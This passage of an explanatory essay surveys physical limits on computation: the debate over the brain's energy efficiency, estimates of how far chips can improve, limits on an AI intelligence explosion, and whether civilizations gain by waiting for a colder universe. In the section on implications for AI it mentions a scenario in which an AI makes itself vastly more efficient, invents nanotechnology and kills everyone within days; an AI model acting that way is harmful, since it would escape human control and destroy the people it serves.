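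Carlsmith needed only an upper bound on the brain's computation. A later dispute on LessWrong, an online forum, was about the brain's energy efficiency, which is harder to establish because it depends on how much useful computation the brain does.

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that the brain is "half a million times less efficient" than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. He reasoned that neurons pump thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of their fibres to be able to fire again. Jacob Cannell argued instead in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its size.

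Cannell first argued that kT ln 2 is too little energy per bit for a useful computer, because thermal noise can flip the bit. The chance of an error falls exponentially as the energy holding the bit in place rises. At 0.02 electronvolts, about kT ln 2, the bit is wrong nearly half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it is wrong about 1 percent of the time, and at 1 electronvolt, about 40 kT, errors are rarer than one in 10¹⁶. Cannell therefore put the energy of a reliable bit at about 50 times Landauer's limit.

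Cannell then argued that a synapse does much more than flip a bit. It multiplies an incoming signal by a stored weight in analog form, representing a number by how many charged particles cross a membrane. Random variation in that number grows with its square root, so telling 256 levels apart (8 bits of precision) takes roughly 256², or 65,000, particles. He rounded this to 100,000 and assumed each would take 0.1 electronvolts. At a combined 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second, the brain's synapses would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

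Cannell's last component was wiring, and he treated a nerve fibre or metal wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses the energy of one bit to pass a bit along. He estimated that the brain's wiring, which is about a million kilometres long and carries 10 bits per second, needs about 1 watt for reliable signals, or 0.1 watts if it tolerates more errors. Since the brain uses only 10 to 20 watts in total, this would leave little room for improvement.

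The two sides' figures are easier to compare for a fixed amount of computation. Suppose the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ eight-bit multiplications per second. The minimum power then depends on what each multiplication has to dissipate:

| Assumed loss | Minimum power | Brain's 20 watts divided by the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 8 erasures per multiplication, at kT ln 2 each | 0.00002 W | 840,000 |
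| 512 erasures per multiplication, at kT ln 2 each | 0.0015 W | 13,000 |
| 512 erasures per multiplication, at 1 electronvolt each | 0.08 W | 240 |
| Cannell's analog synapses and wiring | about 2 W | about 10 |

The first row is close to Yudkowsky's ratio, but it assumes a multiplier that erases no intermediate results and is therefore already mostly reversible. Each later row adds a feature of real computers, whether built or evolved. All four rows also assume that the brain's thinking requires 10¹⁵ multiplications per second. If a better algorithm could do the same work with a thousandth as many, the brain would be a thousand times further from every limit in the table.

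### Does reliable erasure take more energy?

DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, objected to each of Cannell's steps. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, instead of turning it all into heat. Physics also doesn't require a synapse to work in analog form. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers could in principle dissipate less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with thousands for Cannell's synapse.

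Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers, the kind people know how to build. These dissipate the whole energy of a bit. Another commenter complained that "near thermodynamic efficiency limits" sounds much stronger than that, and Cannell agreed that he should have written "limits for conventional computation". But he maintained that, even in principle, erasing a bit with only kT ln 2 of energy would take nearly unlimited time and fail half the time.

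DaemonicSigil tested this in a simulation. A particle stored a bit in one of two states, with a barrier of about 50 kT between them. Erasing the bit crudely, by lifting the particle until it jumped the barrier, used about 20 kT. A more efficient procedure first removed the barrier, which was no longer needed to protect the bit. It slowly lowered the states that formed the barrier while raising the two outer ones, so that the particle moved inward and returned most of the energy. An ordinary slow erasure then erased the bit. The procedure used 0.81 kT in total, with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, and took about nine times as long as erasing a bit that had no barrier.

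Cannell replied that reliably lowering a barrier means moving another bit, which the machine must track or erase. DaemonicSigil pointed out that the barrier moves the same way on every cycle, whatever the bit's value, so its motion carries no information. A spinning wheel with electric charges fixed around its rim could move the barrier this way.

DaemonicSigil is right about the physics. Landauer's own procedure also changes the energies in a fixed way, and the feedback-trap experiment had already achieved complete erasure close to his limit. But Cannell is right about present-day electronics, as the later DRAM experiment illustrates.

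Michael Frank, whom Cannell had quoted in support, eventually joined the discussion and explained that his figure of about 1 electronvolt per operation described conventional designs, which discard the energy of the signal. More complicated methods can in theory come closer to kT ln 2, but they take longer, and most analyses leave out the energy needed to control them. He found it more interesting to avoid erasing bits at all.

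### Do signals have to lose energy in wires?

The objection to Cannell's wiring estimate was more damaging because it also applied to ordinary metal wires. Moving a bit doesn't erase it. As DaemonicSigil noted, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without dissipating energy.

Steven Byrnes's *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) explains why the row of tiles is a poor model of a wire. Landauer's limit would apply to each tile if neighbouring tiles could hold different values and the signal made them match, because that would merge distinguishable states. But when the voltage at one end of a short wire rises gradually, it rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire, so the tiles never hold different values and no states merge. Chips lose energy in their wires because transistors need a much higher voltage than the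 signal does, which is an engineering problem.

Cannell thought his model matched measured losses in chips too well for it to be chance. Byrnes derived a similar figure from ordinary circuit theory and considered the match a coincidence. A worked example by another commenter, spxtr, supported Byrnes because a commercially available coaxial cable appeared to lose less energy than Cannell's minimum.

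Nerve fibres use energy to renew their signals all along their length. Cannell's 1 watt may therefore be a fair estimate for wiring that works like the brain's, but it isn't a minimum for every way of carrying the same messages.

Yudkowsky raised a similar point about synapses in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, a 2023 post by Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel. Each spike releases around 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules at a synapse and moves thousands of ions, all irreversibly. Yudkowsky couldn't see how a synapse like this could be within a factor of a thousand of the limit. Cannell answered that the synapse needs many particles to be precise. That explains why an analog synapse uses so many, but a digital device needs only eight bits to store a value with the same 8-bit precision.

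Conventional digital hardware would not save much energy, however. Carlsmith cites an estimate of 3,000 transistors for an 8-bit multiplier. At 1 electronvolt each, they would dissipate about 3,000 electronvolts per multiplication, the same order of magnitude as Cannell's synapse. Cannell's estimate for synapses holds up fairly well within the class of machines he had in mind.

In July 2023, Gietelink Oldenziel awarded $150 each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil, who had suggested working through the example of a cable. The prizes, which Cannell helped pay for, were for new technical arguments, not for winning the debate. But Gietelink Oldenziel, a self-described layman on the subject who had earlier given a talk on Cannell's view, by then thought the tile model was probably invalid.

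### What each side thought followed for AI

Cannell thought the brain's efficiency affected how suddenly AI could overtake people. If the brain were six orders of magnitude from the practical limit, hardware could keep improving by about that much after AI matched the brain, and AI systems might make those decades of progress in a short time. If the brain is already near the limit, AI reaches human level only when conventional chips have little room left to improve, and progress after that is slower. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he used this argument against a scenario he attributed to Yudkowsky, in which an AI makes itself vastly more efficient, invents powerful nanotechnology and kills everyone within days. Yudkowsky's original passage claimed only that an AI could in principle be much more efficient than a brain.

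Several critics thought the efficiency of the brain hardly mattered. An AI doesn't have to fit inside a skull or live on food, and one commenter suggested that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Byrnes accepted for the sake of argument that an AI might use a thousand times as much power as a brain. That is 20 kilowatts, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour comes to $2 an hour, well below the minimum wage where he lived. He expected the world to run out of chips long before it ran out of electricity for them.

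Cannell agreed that chips were the bottleneck at the time, and that AI would surpass people through scale and speed. But he expected energy to become a larger share of the cost as hardware got cheaper. He put world power production at under 5 terawatts, enough to run only 250 million AIs at 20 kilowatts each. On these figures, hardware's energy efficiency strongly affects how many such AIs the world can run, though it matters little to whether one can outperform a person.

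## How much computation the future could hold

The number of AIs the world could run depends on how efficient chips can become and how much energy people can supply. Forecasters have estimated both, at scales from ordinary chips to whole galaxies.

### The ceiling for ordinary chips

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, modelled the best that conventional chips could ever do. They worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Their model leaves out adiabatic circuits, so every transistor that switches and every wire that charges loses its energy as heat. The energy per FLOP is

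E = N × (Q + C × L × V²).

For each FLOP, N transistors switch, and each switch takes energy Q. Each also charges a wire of length L, with capacitance C per metre, to the supply voltage V. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range, for arithmetic on 4-bit numbers:

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Landauer's limit plus a margin for reliability |
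| Switches per FLOP, N | 30 to 3,000 | A multiplier of about 300 transistors, with few of them switching or with heavy overhead |
| Wire capacitance, C | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m | A tenth of today's value, up to today's value |
| Wire length, L | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the spacing of future transistors |
| Voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Lowest practical value, up to the industry's forecast |

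Random draws from these ranges gave a median ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J for 4-bit operations. A multiplier's circuitry grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes about 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, and the ceiling falls to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J. That is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, an AI chip NVIDIA announced in 2022, which achieves 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J. The uncertainty is large, with one standard deviation either way spanning about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

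The estimate understates the energy needed to access memory, because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic units. By the paper's figures, fetching one bit from a memory chip takes about 5 picojoules, more than 30 times the energy of the 16-bit operation. A chip could approach the ceiling only on tasks that use each fetched number many times.

The efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. NVIDIA's specifications imply that the B200, announced in 2024, performs about 2.3 × 10¹² FLOP/J at 16 bits, which is 1.6 times the H100's efficiency and close to that trend. If the trend has held, the best chips at the end of 2026 do about three times as much computation per joule as the H100. At that rate, chips would reach the median ceiling in the early 2040s.

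Ho and colleagues also estimated the largest training run the ceiling would allow. The world used about 5 × 10²⁰ joules in 2021. With that much energy, chips at the ceiling could perform roughly 10³⁵ FLOP, about 10 billion times the computation that trained GPT-4. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy would cost about $14 trillion. For now hardware is the larger expense, since an H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years. But even if conventional chips were free, a dollar would buy at most about 10²² FLOP with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

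### Why Frank's limit is lower

Michael Frank is more pessimistic about conventional chips. In *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, Frank and Edwards (2023) put them only about a factor of ten from their limit. A factor of two remains on the industry's roadmap, and they think perhaps another factor of four remains after that before thermal noise becomes a problem.

The two estimates differ mainly in the energy per switch. Frank and Edwards expect a typical logic signal to need about 0.2 femtojoules at the end of the roadmap, close to the level where Frank had already expected ordinary logic to stop improving. In Ho and colleagues' median estimate, an entire 4-bit operation takes about that much energy. Even their most pessimistic values for one switch and its wire total only 0.015 femtojoules. The last fourfold reduction would bring Frank and Edwards' figure down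 to 0.05. Using that figure in the Epoch model, with 30 to 300 switches per operation, gives a ceiling at 16 bits of only 3 to 30 times the H100.

Frank and Edwards start from gates that the industry plans to build, while Ho and colleagues start from the smallest parts that physics might allow. The lower estimate is therefore the better guide to the next decade or two. A 200-fold gain would need transistors and wires well beyond anything on the roadmap. Past forecasts also give reason for caution. In 2014 Erik DeBenedictis, then at Sandia National Laboratories, told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that a logic operation took about 50,000 kT and would take about 2,000 kT by 2030. The roadmap projects 0.2 femtojoules for about 2030, which is still 48,000 kT.

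But a chip can do more FLOPs per joule without better transistors. Frank and Edwards compare ASCI Red and Frontier, the world's fastest supercomputers in 1997 and 2022. Frontier did about 42,000 times as much computation per joule. Better devices account for a factor of 200, and better design for a factor of 208. Further design improvements could take chips past Frank's factor of ten.

Slow progress in efficiency also limits speed. Under the roadmap to 2037, a chip of fixed size could do about 15 times as much work, but it would need eight times as much power. A chip like the H100 would draw 5,600 watts instead of 700. Frank and Edwards see adiabatic circuits as the solution, and their preliminary analysis suggests gains of more than 100 times. But the largest gains come when each chip dissipates very little power, so a data centre would need far more chips to do the same work.

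### How far could AI accelerate its own progress?

The research group Forethought looked beyond CMOS in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note on where an "intelligence explosion" would have to stop. In such an explosion, AI systems improve the software, chip designs or factories that produce more AI, and the improved AI then does the same, faster.

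Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule at room temperature. Forethought assumed that an 8-bit FLOP erases about 10 bits, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. It estimated that present chips achieve about 10¹³ FLOP/J, so chips could improve by about 6.5 orders of magnitude, two of them within CMOS. Its figure for present chips is seven times Epoch's figure for the H100, probably because it refers to less precise arithmetic. The B200, for example, does about four times as many operations per joule at 4 bits as at 16.

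A larger energy supply would allow still more computation. Forethought estimated that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity and that this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000 times. Together, these increases would allow about five orders of magnitude more computation. The solar expansion would require a great deal of construction, because 3,000 times present energy use is more than a quarter of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Capturing the Sun's whole output from space would add about nine further orders of magnitude.

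Forethought measured progress in "effective compute", which counts a tenfold improvement in software as equal to ten times as many chips. It estimated that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude. Adding up the orders of magnitude gives a ceiling for each kind of explosion:

| What AI improves | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Software | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Software and chip technology | 18 |
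| Software, chips and chip production, using energy on Earth | 23 |
| The same, using all the Sun's energy | 32 |

These ceilings limit the size of an explosion but are little guide to its speed. Forethought notes that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches any physical limit.

The largest estimate for an explosion on Earth also has the weakest connection to physics, because no physical law sets any of the figures behind it. Forethought assumed that a person learns with about 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime, which is Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about 30 years. It guessed that GPT-6 would need 10²⁹ FLOP, five orders of magnitude more. It then added four to ten orders of magnitude for better training data and for algorithms better than the brain's, and took roughly the middle of the resulting range.

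### How many bits does a FLOP erase?

Forethought assumed 10 bit erasures per FLOP. It counted the 8 bits lost when two 8-bit numbers become one and added two for the intermediate steps, but a conventional circuit erases more bits than that.

The 4-bit multiplier in Ho and colleagues' paper has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders (which add three bits) and 4 half adders (which add two). With random inputs, an AND gate erases 1.19 bits, a full adder also erases 1.19 because it turns three bits into a total between 0 and 3, and a half adder erases 0.5. The whole multiplier therefore erases about 30 bits. An 8-bit version, with 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders, erases about 137. Hänninen and colleagues give a higher figure for an 8-bit multiplier, 512 bits, partly because real adders contain several gates that each erase information.

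The table shows how much the choice matters for 8-bit arithmetic, with present chips at Forethought's 10¹³ FLOP/J:

| Assumption | Ceiling in FLOP/J | Multiple of present chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' median for CMOS | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 120 |
| 512 erasures at 1 electronvolt each | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1,200 |
| 512 erasures at Landauer's limit | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 60,000 |
| 137 erasures at Landauer's limit | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 220,000 |
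| 10 erasures at Landauer's limit | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 million |

A realistic count of erasures lowers Forethought's ceiling by one or two orders of magnitude. Only a mostly reversible multiplier could get down to 10 erasures, and engineers who could build one would have little reason not to reduce the number further.

### Limits on speed

Quantum mechanics limits the speed of reversible computers too. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with energy E needs at least a time πħ/2E to change into a fully distinguishable state, so more energy allows faster changes. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

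The physicist Seth Lloyd applied this theorem to a one-kilogram computer in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000). If all its mass became energy available for computing, the computer would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (E = mc²) and could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Nobody proposes it as a practical design, because its temperature would be hundreds of millions of degrees.

Lloyd's limit depends on the energy a computer contains, which need not be dissipated. Each joule in the machine allows up to 6 × 10³³ operations every second, while a joule used for erasure at room temperature can erase at most 3 × 10²⁰ bits before it is lost as heat. Heat will therefore constrain any computer that erases bits long before it approaches Lloyd's limit.

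In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used Landauer's limit to estimate how much computation the future could hold. A shell of solar collectors around a star like the Sun could supply about 10²⁶ watts, enough for about 10⁴⁷ operations per second near the limit if each operation erases about one bit. Bostrom estimated that probes travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach about 10²⁰ stars before the expansion of the universe put the rest out of reach. Those stars could power 10⁸⁵ operations over the 10¹⁸ seconds that a typical star shines, enough for at least 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives. Bostrom thought the true number was probably larger, partly because a civilization could use reversible computing or wait until the universe was colder.

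### Waiting for a colder universe

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković proposed an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of aliens in such a large and old universe. They suggested that advanced civilizations have already spread through space and are now aestivating, or waiting in a dormant state, as some animals do through a hot summer.

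Landauer's limit, kT ln 2 per erased bit, falls in proportion to temperature. Even aliens with reversible computers would have to erase some bits to correct errors. In a 2024 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Physical limits and the long-term future*, Sandberg still held that error correction will probably use the most energy in the long run.

The coldest place to send the heat from erasing bits is the cosmic background radiation, now at about 3 kelvin. As space expands, the radiation cools, until in about 1.4 trillion years it reaches a minimum of 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin that the expansion sets. A joule would then be enough to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it is today. On these figures, the mass of the Earth would support more computation in the far future than the observable universe could now.

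The practical gain is much smaller by Sandberg and colleagues' own calculations. Near the final temperature, even a civilization the size of a supercluster of galaxies would take 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from one erasure. They considered 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic, because below that temperature most errors come from quantum effects, which further cooling doesn't reduce. The universe reaches 10⁻⁸ kelvin in about 270 billion years, when the gain over today is a factor of about 300 million.

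### Does erasure really get cheaper?

Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel dispute the argument in *Comment on ‘The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi’s paradox’* (2019). They accept that error correction requires erasure and that erasing into a colder background takes less energy, but they deny that the entropy has to go into the background.

In one model, a civilization can erase more bits with the same energy by waiting. It has a memory full of random bits, a store of energy that can do work but can't absorb entropy, and a background that slowly cools. The entropy from erasing N bits, Nk ln 2, can go only into the background. At background temperature T, this takes NkT ln 2 of energy from the store, so each erasure uses less energy as the background cools.

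A real store of energy can usually absorb entropy. Take two blocks of metal, one at 400 kelvin and one at 100, each of which needs 1 joule to warm by 1 kelvin. An engine running between them can power the erasure of bits and put the resulting heat into the cooler block until both blocks are at 250 kelvin. By then their combined entropy has risen by 0.446 joules per kelvin, enough to erase about 5 × 10²² bits. This number doesn't depend on the temperature of space. The erasures have used up negentropy, one bit for each bit erased, and all the energy is still in the blocks.

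The civilization can therefore still use the warm blocks in the far future by running an engine between them and the cold background. If it had left them untouched until then, it would get exactly 5 × 10²² more erasures at the end, the same number it had given up earlier, so it gains nothing by waiting. Letting heat escape into space now does waste the later opportunity, because nobody can recover that heat.

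Waiting helps only after a civilization has brought everything it controls to a single temperature. It would then gain almost nothing by using each small drop in the background temperature as it came, but could erase vastly more bits by waiting for the coldest background. Even then, instead of waiting, it could enclose some of the background radiation in a large container and use it as another store once its temperature differed from that of the background outside. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting makes sense only once a civilization has taken over and used up all the matter it can reach.

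This undermines the explanation for why we see no signs of alien civilizations. Stars are wasting negentropy, so a civilization that cares about future computation has a reason to act now, perhaps visibly. In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson adds that aliens might well run their computers slowly to reduce friction, but should start as soon as possible.

Sandberg confirmed that Bennett and colleagues had summarised the original argument fairly. The original authors also helped them by email, without endorsing their model. The 2017 paper had already noted that erasure could use up an ordered store of something other than energy, but assumed that making such a store would take work unless nature supplied one. Bennett and colleagues reply that nature supplies it in abundance. On the podcast, Sandberg gave a simple example of the principle: a computer with blank memory can swap an unwanted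 bit for a known zero without using energy, until the memory fills up.

The reply does not settle how much computation the far future could hold. A civilization that used its negentropy early and saved its energy could still get the later gain, if there is one. Bennett and colleagues doubt that either side's simple model works at the far future's low temperatures, because a finite region may contain too little background radiation to absorb the entropy.
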